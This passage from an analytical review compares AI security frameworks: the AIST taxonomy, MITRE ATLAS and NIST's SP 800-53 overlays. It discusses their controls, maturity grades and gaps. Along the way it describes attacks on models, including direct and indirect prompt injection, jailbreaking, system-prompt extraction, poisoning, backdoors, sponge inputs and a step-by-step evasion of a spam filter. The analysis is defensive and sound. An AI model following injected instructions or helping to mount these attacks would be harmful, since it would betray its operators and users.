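- Leakage of training data: detecting or altering malicious inputs (C6.2)

The mark reflects how much research exists on a control, not how well the control works, so an unmarked control may have been studied in dozens of papers and still fail. No control against evasion is marked, although Kawamoto and colleagues warn that detectors of adversarial examples can fail and should serve only as a secondary measure. The detection of poisoned models is also unmarked, even though they cite a cryptographic method for planting undetectable backdoors.

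Sponge attacks were new in 2023, as the first paper on them had appeared only two years earlier. Progress was slow at first. According to *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey from March 2025, researchers had proposed only one defence, and it was unclear whether it worked against more than one attack. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, found many more. Examples from their survey correspond to the six marked controls roughly as follows:

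| Marked control | Later work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C6.2 Detect or alter inputs | Resizing images before an object detector processes them | About 90% less time spent on the step under attack |
| C2.4d Change the training data | Adding sentences with about a fifth of the words swapped or replaced | Slowdown almost gone; 8 to 18 percentage points less accuracy |
| C4.5d Change the training method | Training an object detector to resist slowdown | From 13 to 43 frames per second under attack |
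| C5.4d Measure robustness | No common measure | Studies report time, energy and operations in ways that are hard to compare |
| C5.5d Improve the finished model | Pruning, or removing parts of the network | Energy overhead down from about 4× to 1.3×; some loss of accuracy |
| C6.4 Restrict what attackers observe | Making one step take the same time for every input | Timing of that step no longer depends on the input |

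Pruning is convenient because developers already use it to fit models onto small devices. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) pruned models it had made vulnerable to sponge attacks, removing 10% to 50% of the weights in some tests. This significantly reduced the extra energy use and delay.

The gap has therefore narrowed but not closed. Gu and colleagues found no defence that protects comprehensively, and none shown to withstand attackers who adapt to it. In one case, researchers tested twelve ways of cleaning inputs for a small device that sends difficult inputs to the cloud. Attacks that took the cleaning into account still made the device send at least 99.8% of inputs to the cloud.

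The strongest control is in a different table of the taxonomy, which lists controls common to all threats. There, Kawamoto and colleagues recommend monitoring time and energy use and stopping any computation that exceeds a threshold (C6.5). Gu and colleagues likewise conclude that only hard limits guarantee a maximum on how long a model reasons. Such limits also help outside language models. In a test on object-tracking software, a defence built around them cut the time for the tracking step under attack from 140 to 6 milliseconds and the share of missed deadlines from 100% to 0.7%. However, a limit can also cut off honest users, for instance when a difficult question needs a long answer.

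ENISA's row on sponge examples is much less helpful. The only control it lists is to control all data that the model uses, and the example methods are mostly ways to clean training data. They do not stop someone from sending a trained model an input that takes a lot of computation.

Research on defences against model extraction has also advanced. Another survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), lists several that change how a model is trained (C4.5b). One of them, Beowulf, adds dummy classes during training to mislead anyone who tries to copy the model. Kawamoto and colleagues suggested combining several models (C5.5b), and *MISLEADER* (2025) develops this idea with groups of distilled models, which learn by imitating another model.

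However, one suggestion under C4.5b has fared badly. Kawamoto and colleagues cited experiments in which models were harder to copy if their developers had trained them from scratch instead of starting from a public model. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested this on three image classifiers, attacking each in 180 ways. They measured fidelity, the share of n test images for which the copy f̂ gives the same label as the original f:

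fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. With 45,000 queries, the best copy of a model trained from scratch reached a fidelity of 93.5%, compared with 96.8% for a model of the same design that started from public weights. The model trained from scratch was also less accurate (93.6% against 97.1%), which could explain the gap, because copies learn a model's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. The result reversed when the attacker also trained from scratch. Using artificial images, such a copy reached a fidelity of 68% for the model trained from scratch and 51% for the model that started from public weights. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that training from scratch does not make a model harder to steal, and their results suggest that it mainly changes which kind of copy works best.

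### Vulnerabilities worded as missing controls

The vulnerability column is the weakest part of the taxonomy. Of the 38 vulnerabilities, 28 are written as "lack of" followed by the control listed beside them. Two more describe a missing control in other words, such as "not restricting the disclosure" of datasets and models. Six describe a susceptibility to attack, such as a component that malfunctions on adversarial examples, but not its cause. The last two are general entries for weaknesses in conventional software and in the computing environment.

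ENISA's table also describes vulnerabilities as missing controls. It pairs "Lack of control for poisoning" with the instruction to integrate poisoning control, and a lack of documentation with documentation requirements. But some of its entries name a real property of the system, such as "too much information about the model given in its outputs", which anyone can check by sending the model an input and examining the output.

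A vulnerability is supposed to be a weakness of an asset, but the lack of a process to detect poisoning (V2.3) is a fact about the organisation. It gives the mail provider nothing to test in the filter or its data, and it does not indicate how many false reports it would take to change the filter's verdicts. Installing a detector formally removes the vulnerability, even if the detector misses every report from the spammer. Conversely, a provider that trains only on mail sorted by its own staff is much safer, but it still has V1.1 if it has no formal process for evaluating data sources.

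Numbered software flaws are far more specific than "lack of a process", which can't be found by looking up a product's version. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a particular flaw in particular versions of a product. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that finds a web server running Apache version 2.2.31. A lookup shows that this version has the flaw CVE-2017-9788 and needs an update. The administrator can install the update and scan again.

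The vaguer wording does make a useful audit checklist, though. An auditor can ask to see the process for detecting poisoned data, and ask who runs it and when they last did so, without knowing how to attack a model. The wording is also conventional. Kawamoto and colleagues wanted their work to be consistent with the ISO/IEC 27000 family, and ISO/IEC 27005 also includes missing safeguards among its examples of vulnerabilities. A company that already keeps a risk register in this style can add the new entries directly.

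The comparison with CVE numbers is also somewhat unfair. Spring and colleagues distinguish flaws in a product from categories of weakness, which belong in other lists. The entry for adversarial examples in one such list, MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, refers to "inadequate detection or handling" of altered inputs, which is also a missing control. Even many specific flaws, such as wrongly set file permissions, never receive a CVE number.

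Flaws in learned models are especially hard to number. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers of their choosing. The note has an internal number but no CVE number. The flaw affects a huge range of products and has no patch. If a table listed "the model has adversarial examples" as a vulnerability, almost every team would have to tick it. Teams differ in what they do about the flaw, and the "lack of" entries at least record that.

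Spring and colleagues argue that a trained model is fairly clearly a product and could have a CVE number. A backdoor in a particular file that thousands of people have downloaded would be a natural candidate, because users could look up the number and replace the file.

A team can also make each existing entry more useful by adding a test. For V2.3, the mail provider could plant 200 false reports in a copy of its training data and record how many its detector finds. The entry would then contain a number the provider could try to improve, as well as a yes or no for the auditor.

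### What the taxonomy leaves out

Kawamoto and colleagues limited the taxonomy to centralized supervised learning and left unsupervised, reinforcement, online and distributed learning for future work. The taxonomy therefore does not cover a phone keyboard that learns on its users' devices. It does cover models that are retrained periodically, such as the spam filter, but not models that update continuously.

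It also has no entry for prompt injection. Kawamoto and colleagues started from assets but still relied on published research for the attacks, so they missed it. The closest control is again C6.5, since a monitoring program could stop a mail assistant from forwarding an entire inbox.

The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks. If an employee accidentally labels a month of spam as legitimate mail, the mistake may damage the filter as much as poisoning would, but only ENISA's table has a row for human error.

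The taxonomy also excludes ordinary theft, such as breaking into the server and downloading the filter. It does cover a competitor who copies the filter by sending it thousands of messages. Kawamoto and colleagues leave break-ins to existing security standards. But a team should still consider the two problems together, because a thief who has the model's parameters can use them to craft adversarial examples without sending the provider any queries.

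## MITRE ATLAS: attack techniques linked to mitigations

ATLAS describes the individual steps attackers take and links them to mitigations. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders operate in ordinary computer networks. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, whereas ENISA's table has not changed since 2021. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Later releases have probably changed these numbers slightly.

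### Tactics, techniques and case studies

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 come from ATT&CK and two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access means gaining access to a model through its normal interface, through a product built on it or by obtaining its parameters. AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack for a particular model, for instance by poisoning the model.

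A technique is a way of reaching a goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. One technique can serve several goals. For example, an attacker may "jailbreak" a language model (get it to ignore its safety rules) to evade its defences or to use tools that are normally off limits.

Evasion shows how this differs from the earlier tables. ENISA has one row for it and one for its sub-threat. In ATLAS, a spammer who wants to get past a mail filter may use five techniques in turn:

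- Acquire Public AI Artifacts: download a public model that resembles the filter
- Create Proxy AI Model: turn it into a stand-in for the filter
- Craft Adversarial Data: reword a message until the stand-in passes it
- Verify Attack: send a test message through the real filter
- Evade AI Model: send the spam

Splitting the attack into steps shows the mail provider where it could interfere. The provider can avoid announcing which public model it started from, which makes a good stand-in harder to build. It can do little about the middle steps, because the spammer carries them out on their own computer. MITRE warns that even the test is hard to spot, since it may take very few queries.

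A case study describes one attack in the same vocabulary, with a technique for each step. The case studies include both real incidents and exercises by researchers. In October 2021, MITRE began showing examples from them on the technique pages, so a reader can go from a general description to a specific attack (MITRE, 2021).

MITRE also labels each technique with the systems it applies to: predictive AI (such as a spam filter), generative AI, AI agents, or "enterprise" (ordinary company IT). Thirty-two of the 101 techniques have only the enterprise label, so almost a third of the catalogue is conventional security. Another 34 apply only to generative AI or agents, and three apply only to predictive AI. The remaining 32 span several groups.

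Given these numbers, ATLAS is no longer heavily focused on traditional machine-learning attacks such as data poisoning, although an independent write-up, *MITRE ATLAS*, describes it that way. The write-up also says that many of these attacks are out of scope for a company that builds on a purchased language model. This is still true, because such a company cannot clean the model's training data, and ATLAS does not label which techniques are the supplier's responsibility.

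### Direct prompt injection, from description to case study

Direct prompt injection is entry AML.T0051.000. The first four digits identify the technique, LLM Prompt Injection, and the last three identify the sub-technique. The entry describes an attacker who types malicious instructions directly into a language model, either to gain a foothold in the system or to misuse the model itself. For example, a customer might tell a shop's support chatbot to ignore its refund limit. The entry is labelled generative AI and agents, and its maturity grade is "realized", the highest of three.

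PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists the parent technique under the Execution tactic. MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code, which fits loosely. The customer's message is plain English, but a language model that acts on it follows it much as a computer runs code.

PromptRiskDB lists two mitigations for the sub-technique. One is AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), which belongs to the deployment and monitoring stages. According to a note on the link, it is included because logs can help identify unsafe prompts that someone has submitted. Logging does not stop the chatbot from paying the refund, but the shop would learn about it afterwards if somebody read the logs.

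One of the case studies for this entry is a February 2026 exercise in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to inject instructions into the AI agent OpenClaw. It is an odd choice because injecting instructions through a web page is indirect prompt injection, which has its own sub-technique. The exercise also cannot justify the grade "realized", which requires a real attacker, so readers have to look in another case for evidence for the grade.

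### No vulnerability column

A technique entry in the data file has fields for the description, the references, the systems concerned, the maturity grade and, where there is one, the matching ATT&CK technique. It has no field for the weakness that the attacker exploits. MITRE describes the weakness behind prompt injection in its separate Common Weakness Enumeration, where it explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate and often cannot tell which ones are malicious. The ATLAS entry for prompt injection does not refer to this description.

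ATLAS leaves out vulnerabilities, which keeps its entries close to the evidence. After an incident, investigators can often reconstruct what the attacker did from logs and files, but they may not be able to tell why it worked. Leaving out vulnerabilities also avoids "lack of" entries like those in the AIST taxonomy.

A team deciding which mitigations it needs has to read the technique descriptions to work out which attacks are possible on its system. Suppose a company's mail assistant can read messages but has no permission to send them, so injected instructions cannot make it forward the inbox. To see that the missing permission matters, the team has to read the description of Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation and notice that the technique needs a tool that can write or send something.

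Some descriptions mention a weakness in passing. According to the description of Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, developers often leave passwords and keys in poorly protected configuration files for convenience. This helps someone reading the entry, but a team cannot sort or filter 178 entries by weakness.

MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, does not yet offer any for direct prompt injection, which MITRE calls *Direct*. D3FEND infers links between attacks and defences from the files, messages and other digital objects that both involve, and its page for this technique has no such objects yet.

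### Where the entries come from

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study, and much of the recent material comes from companies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the main channel, the Secure AI project. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies, started the project in 2024. By the time this phase ended with the April 2026 updates, it had helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. The project also produced the first "rapid response" report, meant to provide guidance soon after a major incident.

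In September 2025, MITRE added another 15 techniques and sub-techniques about AI agents. It worked on them with Zenity, which sells security for agents.

Companies that defend large systems see attacks that academics do not, which is the main advantage of collecting entries from companies over ENISA's reading of published papers. But relying on companies also affects which attacks are included. Of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank, five are banks and several sell security products or advice, while only one runs hospitals. A security vendor has good reason to document the attacks its product addresses. This doesn't make the entries wrong, but the number of entries on a subject reflects who contributed as well as how active attackers are.

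### How strong the evidence is

The September 2025 release, version 5.0.0, added a maturity grade to every technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for ATLAS, define three grades by the evidence behind a technique. The July 2026 file has 178 techniques and sub-techniques, which divide as follows:

| Grade | Evidence | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
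| Feasible | Works in a research or academic setting | 5 | 13 | 10% |
| Demonstrated | Works in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system | 51 | 41 | 52% |
| Realized | A real attacker has used it in an incident | 45 | 23 | 38% |

A red team is a group that tests a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. More than half the catalogue is therefore based on tests and demonstrations, with no known use by criminals or spies.

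A single incident can account for several of the 68 realized entries. A thief who logs in with a stolen password, collects model files and sends them abroad has used at least three techniques. A parent technique and its sub-technique may also rest on the same case. Many of the realized techniques are not strictly attacks on AI. Establish Accounts, for instance, means signing up for services, and Acquire Infrastructure can mean renting a server.

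In real incidents, attackers have used 17 of the 32 techniques that concern only ordinary company IT, and seven of the 34 that concern only generative AI or agents. Another 25 of those 34 have been demonstrated. Researchers may find such attacks faster than criminals adopt them, or criminals may use them without anyone noticing, but the grades are not enough to tell which.

The attacks that ENISA and AIST cover are spread across all three grades:

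| Attack | Entry in ATLAS | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evade AI Model | Realized |
| Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| Use of a backdoor | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Demonstrated |
| Model extraction | Extract AI Model | Realized |
| Membership inference | Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible |
| Sponge examples | Resource-Intensive Queries | Feasible |
| Prompt injection by a user | Direct | Realized |
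| Prompt injection through other material | Indirect | Demonstrated |

Neither older table provides this information. The grades at least separate attacks that have happened from attacks that work in a laboratory.

Still, a low grade is weak evidence that an attack is rare, because attacks that victims notice tend to get higher grades. Customers complain when spam gets past a filter. Someone who uses membership inference on a hospital's model can learn that a neighbour was a patient by sending a few ordinary-looking queries, which leave nothing behind that anyone would report.

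The grades also depend on what someone has documented, sometimes with strange results. MITRE grades searching preprint servers for a target's research as demonstrated, but searching journals and conference papers as only feasible, though anyone with library access can do it. It also grades Extract LLM System Prompt, which means getting a model to reveal its operator's standing instructions, as feasible, while a nearly identical entry under Discover LLM System Information is graded as demonstrated.

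The clearest mistake is the maturity grade for Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, which covers fraud with cloned voices and faces. MITRE grades it as feasible, yet the entry itself cites several reported cases, including one in which the engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million to a fake finance chief. The ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, which Cunningham and Dotter recommend for setting priorities. A bank that filtered for realized techniques would see the general phishing entry but not the one on deepfakes.

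Even a correct grade does not measure how often a technique is used or how much damage it does. One incident anywhere is enough for "realized", so a team cannot use the grade as the likelihood in a risk assessment. A team can reasonably start with the realized techniques that fit its system, then look at the demonstrated ones, and drop a technique only after considering how much harm it could do.

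### Growth since 2021

MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques (MITRE, 2021). The release notes list no mitigations. The earliest four mitigations in the current file date from April 2023, so ATLAS seems to have had none for almost two years.

| Release | Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
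| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | About 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The figures for version 5.1.0 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the May 2026 counts of techniques and case studies come from CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. EC-Council, a training company, reports the 35 mitigations and a combined total of 170 techniques and sub-techniques. It does not name a release, but its case study count matches the May figure.

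Cunningham and Dotter announced the change to monthly releases that same month, and the version numbers now show the year and month. The July release still has 101 techniques, although three of them date from June or July, so MITRE must have merged or removed about as many. The number of sub-techniques rose to 77. Part of this growth comes from dividing existing techniques more finely rather than from new kinds of attack. In July, for example, MITRE split AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques, according to whether the attacker tampers with a tool's description, code or answers.

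Between September 2025 and May 2026, techniques and sub-techniques together grew by 52%, case studies by 73% and mitigations by 35%. Attack entries per mitigation rose from 4.3 to 4.9. This may reflect how broadly mitigations are defined rather than defence falling behind. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) for ATT&CK, the parent catalogue, changed its mitigations from free text to broad categories such as "Multi-factor Authentication", each of which can apply to dozens of techniques. ATLAS follows the same pattern. By October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATT&CK, the part covering company networks had 44 mitigations. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) show that a year later it had 15 more techniques and sub-techniques and still 44 mitigations. That is 16 attack entries per mitigation, far more than in ATLAS.

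The number of mitigations also misses revisions. MITRE rewrote or edited all four of the oldest ones in July 2026.

A technique with no linked mitigation is a better sign of a gap. For example, PromptRiskDB's page for *LLM Prompt Crafting* lists no mitigations, although attackers have used the technique in real incidents. The page probably lists none because the technique consists of writing and refining prompts in advance, which a defender can neither see nor prevent. The defences belong to the next step, when the attacker sends the prompt. An empty cell in ATLAS can therefore mean either that nobody has found a defence or that the defence belongs to another step, and the reader has to work out which.

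Frequent releases also let errors through. In the July file, the entry on using stolen session cookies refers readers to the technique for stealing them but gives the number of a different technique, Deploy AI Agent. The description of how attackers obtain generative AI contains leftover template code where a link should be. A person will understand both entries despite the errors, but many teams load ATLAS into security software automatically (it comes in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat data), and the software will follow the wrong link.

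### How specific the mitigations are

Mitigations in ATLAS read like short policy statements. For example, Limit Public Release of Information (AML.M0000) advises companies to publish less about the AI in their products, and about their researchers, departments and premises, because an attacker might use these to infer details about the AI. It does not explain how to weigh this advice against the benefits of publishing research.

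Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002) is more concrete. It recommends returning only what the application needs and lists what to withhold or round off, including confidence scores and the ranking of classes. A mail provider could easily apply this by having its filter return "spam" or "not spam" without a percentage. But if a partner company needs the percentages, the entry gives no guidance on whether to round them to the nearest 1% or the nearest 10%, or on how to check that the rounding makes an attack harder.

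Predictive AI Model Hardening (AML.M0003) names methods such as adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, but it does not set a required level of robustness. ATLAS mitigation entries are generally about as detailed as ENISA's control definitions and less detailed than ENISA's annex of example methods. Their advantage is that each link between a mitigation and a technique has a note explaining what the mitigation does against that technique.

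ATLAS can be criticized for relying on documented attacks and for prescribing no controls. The first criticism is accurate, since even the lowest grade requires that someone has made the attack work. ENISA's and AIST's tables have the same limitation, but ATLAS catches up with new attacks faster. It added prompt injection in October 2023, about a year after the name came into use, and the delay can now be much shorter. On November 3, 2025, Microsoft described malware that received its commands through an OpenAI API, and MITRE added a technique for this on December 24. The catalogue does not help a company that is attacked before the relevant entry is added, or by a method nobody has published.

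ATLAS has included mitigations since 2023, but adopting them is optional. It does not specify a minimum set for a hospital or a bank, rank the mitigations for a technique by importance, or provide a test of whether a team has implemented one properly.

Others have begun to develop tests for mitigations. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) covers one mitigation, the guidelines that developers give a generative model, and proposes automated checks during development of how well they hold up against prompt injection. Members of Secure AI have written scripts that carry out prompt injection against a company chatbot, and they plan to connect them to Caldera, MITRE's software for simulating attacks. A shop could run such a script before and after changing its chatbot's guidelines and count how many refunds the attack obtains each time.

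MITRE's mapping from ATLAS to NIST's SP 800-53 is useful to an organisation that must show an auditor which controls it has adopted, because a list of options is not enough for that purpose.

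## NIST's overlays: attacks mapped to existing federal controls

An auditor needs a fixed list of controls and a way to check each one. US federal agencies already have both for ordinary IT in SP 800-53 and its companion documents, and NIST is extending that catalogue to machine learning. Each overlay links attacks from a NIST taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53 and explains how to apply those controls to one kind of AI system. NIST (2026) described the method in January in an annotated outline of its overlay for predictive AI, which sorts things or forecasts events rather than generating new text or images.

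### The attack taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that NIST numbers AI 100-2, gave each type of attack an identifier. They worked from a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, much as ENISA had. Their index has five classes, according to what the attacker achieves:

- NISTAML.01, availability
- NISTAML.02, integrity
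- NISTAML.03, privacy: information about the data, the model or its users leaks
- NISTAML.04, misuse: someone uses a generative model for purposes its operator forbids
- NISTAML.05, supply chain: the harm arrives through a supplier's component

Below the classes are 23 attacks. Fifteen apply to predictive AI and 13 to generative AI, with five in both groups.

The second digit of an identifier usually shows the class, so membership inference (NISTAML.033) is a privacy attack. But prompt injection (.018) appears in four classes, because attackers can use it for many purposes. A full search for model poisoning needs three identifiers: .011 for attacks meant to make the system useless, .026 for attacks meant to produce wrong results, and .051 for attacks that come through a supplier.

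Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker knows and can do. The overlay uses only the taxonomy's identifiers, which include little of this information. The taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker and does not recommend how much risk to accept. In June 2025 NIST noted on its web page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the page with most of the index contains an error, so a team that copies the identifiers should check for a correction.

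### The control catalogue and the moderate baseline

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the current revision of SP 800-53, covers threats including hostile attacks, human errors and natural disasters. Each control has a code. SC-05, for example, is Denial-of-Service Protection, in the System and Communications Protection family. A number in brackets marks an enhancement to the base control, such as SC-05(03), which adds detection and monitoring. Some controls have blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, where an organisation fills in details such as how often to run a scan.

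An agency rates each system by the harm that a security failure could do, then implements the baseline of controls that NIST publishes for that rating rather than the whole catalogue. A moderate rating means that the harm could be serious but not severe or catastrophic. The overlays assume that the AI system has this rating and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline.

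NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* supports reusing SP 800-53 because it is familiar and because AI systems run on ordinary IT infrastructure, which needs the ordinary controls anyway.

### From an attack to a tailored control

NIST builds an overlay in three steps:

1. Map the attacks and mitigations in the taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline.
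3. Tailor the controls to a use case.

The outline has two use cases. In one, a model reads sensor data to predict equipment failures and order repairs. In the other, a model screens job applicants. NIST worked out 11 controls as examples and named another 48 that it may include.

The baseline controls remain in the overlay after Step 2. Five of the 11 worked examples are in the baseline, and NIST kept them because they need explanation when the system contains a model. For example, CM-02 requires a record of a system's approved configuration. An experienced administrator might list the operating system and the database but omit the machine-learning libraries and the model's architecture, so NIST adds these.

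Tailoring can change a control's requirement, fill in its parameters or expand its discussion. All 11 examples expand the discussion, which in SP 800-53 explains a control without adding to what it requires. None changes the requirement, and only RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, also fills in a parameter. NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. The other four baseline controls gain only discussion, so an auditor who tests only the requirement would find nothing new to check in them.

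### AC-06, Least Privilege

Least privilege means giving people and programs only the access they need for their work. NIST's entry for it has six fields:

| Field | Content for AC-06 |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation's existing identity and access system may also cover the AI system |
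| Tailoring | Discussion: set minimum rights for users, services, models and pipelines; consider separate identities for training, running and monitoring the model |
| Attack identifiers | NISTAML.011 (model poisoning), NISTAML.013 (data poisoning) |

Suppose an agency trains a model on sensor readings to predict when its water pumps will fail. The baseline field shows that the agency should already have AC-06, so it needs only to extend existing work. "Continuous" means that the control applies throughout; the other options are training, deployment and maintenance. Based on the assumption, the agency should look first at the system that already manages its staff accounts.

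The tailoring field would add the most. The agency could give the training program an account that can read the sensor records but not change them. The program that runs the finished model could have an account that can load the model but not overwrite it, and the monitoring program could have one that can only read results. An intruder who took over the account that runs the model could not use it to poison the training data.

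The last field links the control back to the taxonomy, where the agency can read about both attacks. NIST cites only .011, in which someone who can overwrite the model makes it useless. It should also cite .026, in which they make the model miss failures in one particular pump, because least privilege helps equally against both. NIST also doesn't explain how the control counters either attack, whereas MITRE writes a note for each such link in ATLAS. The identifiers are spelled differently here, with a space after "NIST", which matters because NIST plans to publish the finished overlays as data for software to read.

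AC-06 also doesn't help if someone tampers with a pump's sensor, because the false readings arrive through an account that is authorized to send them. SI-10(05), one of the 48 other controls, restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, but the agency already treats its own sensor as a trusted source.

Still, the entry would save an agency a good deal of work, because the agency already has someone responsible for AC-06, a description of it in the system's security plan and a record of past assessments. The assumption field is also an improvement on ENISA's table, which doesn't list what else must be in place for a control to work.

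### Attacks that fit SP 800-53 badly

NIST's worked examples cite ten of the 15 predictive attacks:

| Attack | NISTAML | Worked controls that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning (availability) | .011 | AC-06 |
| Clean-label poisoning | .012 | None |
| Data poisoning | .013 | AC-06, SA-11(02) |
| Energy-latency attack (sponge examples) | .014 | None |
| Clean-label backdoor | .021 | None |
| Evasion | .022 | CM-04, SA-11(02), SA-15(01), SA-15(08) |
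| Backdoor poisoning | .023 | None |
| Targeted poisoning | .024 | CM-02, RA-05 |
| Black-box evasion | .025 | None |
| Model poisoning (integrity) | .026 | CM-02, RA-05, SI-03(08) |
| Model extraction | .031 | SC-05(03), SC-07(10), SI-04(02) |
| Reconstruction of training data | .032 | SC-07(10) |
| Membership inference | .033 | SC-07(10) |
| Property inference | .034 | SC-07(10) |
| Model poisoning (supply chain) | .051 | SA-11(02) |

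In clean-label attacks, the attacker plants bad examples but cannot control their labels. In black-box evasion, the attacker can query the model but not see inside it. Property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a disease.

An empty cell may only mean that NIST has not covered the attack yet, since it has not assigned identifiers to the 48 other controls. But some attacks will remain hard to match to a control. Under the four controls for evasion, a team analyses the impact of changes, models threats, sets quality metrics and reuses what it knows about past vulnerabilities, but none of this makes a model harder to fool. SI-10, Information Input Validation, is on the longer list, but input validation usually checks such things as length, character set and permitted values. A spam message with a few words swapped passes all of these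 checks because it is still a valid message.

The most useful control against evasion is probably SA-15(01), Quality Metrics. NIST suggests metrics for resilience to known attacks and expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses its targets. A team could use robust accuracy, the share of n test inputs that the model classifies correctly even after any change up to size r:

robust accuracy(r) = (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ + δ; θ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r]

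Here h is the model, θ its parameters, yᵢ the correct answer for xᵢ and ‖δ‖ the size of the change. A team usually cannot try every δ, so it runs the best attacks it has, and the result may make the model look more robust than it is. NIST sets neither r nor a pass mark, so although an auditor can use the control to ask for a number, the team decides what that number should be.

Backdoors are harder still to address with existing controls. SI-07 covers the integrity of software and information, and SR-04 covers provenance, the record of where a component came from. An agency can use them to confirm that a model file is the one its publisher released. But if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, the file will pass this check even though it contains a backdoor.

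SP 800-53 has suitable controls for sponge examples, but the overlays don't map the attack to them properly. The longer list includes SC-05 but omits SC-06, Resource Availability, which can set quotas on computing resources. Such quotas are close to the hard limits that Gu and colleagues found most dependable. The worked entry for SC-05(03), which covers denial of service, is the obvious place to cite sponge examples, but it cites model extraction instead. This looks like a mistake, though it could be deliberate, since the entry mentions "uncontrolled queries" and extraction takes many queries.

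Other choices are also odd. NIST quotes the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI when discussing how to prevent leaks from predictive models. The longer list includes automatic voltage controls, which protect hardware, and SA-17(03), Formal Correspondence, which requires developers to show that a system matches a formal specification. That can work for software that enforces access rights, but hardly for a spam filter trained on examples.

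NIST's template has a place for controls missing from SP 800-53, and NIST has asked reviewers to propose some. ENISA and AIST could supply candidates, such as removing suspicious samples from the training data or checking a trained model for backdoors.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result, should be easy to map to an existing control. SP 800-53 already includes it as SI-19(06), and NIST has put it on the longer list. Under this control, an organisation adds random noise to the results of calculations before reporting them, to avoid disclosing personal information. The control's discussion section also mentions machine-learning classifiers.

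But the wording doesn't settle where the noise goes. A hospital could add it once, during training. The guarantee then holds however many questions people put to the finished model. Or the hospital could train normally and add noise to each answer. In that case every answer uses up some privacy. If each one is ε₀-differentially private, the simplest bound for k answers is

ε = k · ε₀

With ε₀ = 0.1, a thousand answers bring ε to 100, which is too high to provide a useful privacy guarantee. A finer calculation gives a lower but still high total. Both designs add noise before reporting results, so the hospital could claim that either one satisfies SI-19(06).

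The wording also does not specify whom the guarantee protects. The usual definition, which ENISA's readers would assume, compares two datasets that differ in one record. If a patient has m records, including that patient can make an outcome up to e^(mε) times as likely. For ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.1 for a patient with one record and 7.4 for a patient with 20. A chronically ill patient may well have that many.

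SI-19(06) has no blank for ε or the unit of protection. NIST could add both, because an overlay may change a control's language. A tailored version might require noise during training, with ε no higher than 1 for each patient. Without such tailoring, the control is as vague as ENISA's advice on differential privacy.

### Without the baseline

The overlays depend heavily on controls they do not contain. NIST assumes that an organisation already has a risk management process, a cybersecurity programme and the moderate baseline in place. It also allows an overlay to include an enhancement without its base control, because it assumes the organisation has already implemented that control.

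A small clinic may have none of this. Suppose it picks SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration, from the overlay and tests whether patients' data can leak through its model's answers. If it never implemented SC-07, the base control for protecting network boundaries, a visitor on the guest Wi-Fi might still be able to copy the model and the patient records directly, which is a larger problem than the leaks it tested for.

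Clinics and other private organisations may well use the overlays this way. NIST presents them as voluntary and tells organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like. ENISA avoided the problem by including conventional controls in its own table, but this made the list longer and repeated older standards.

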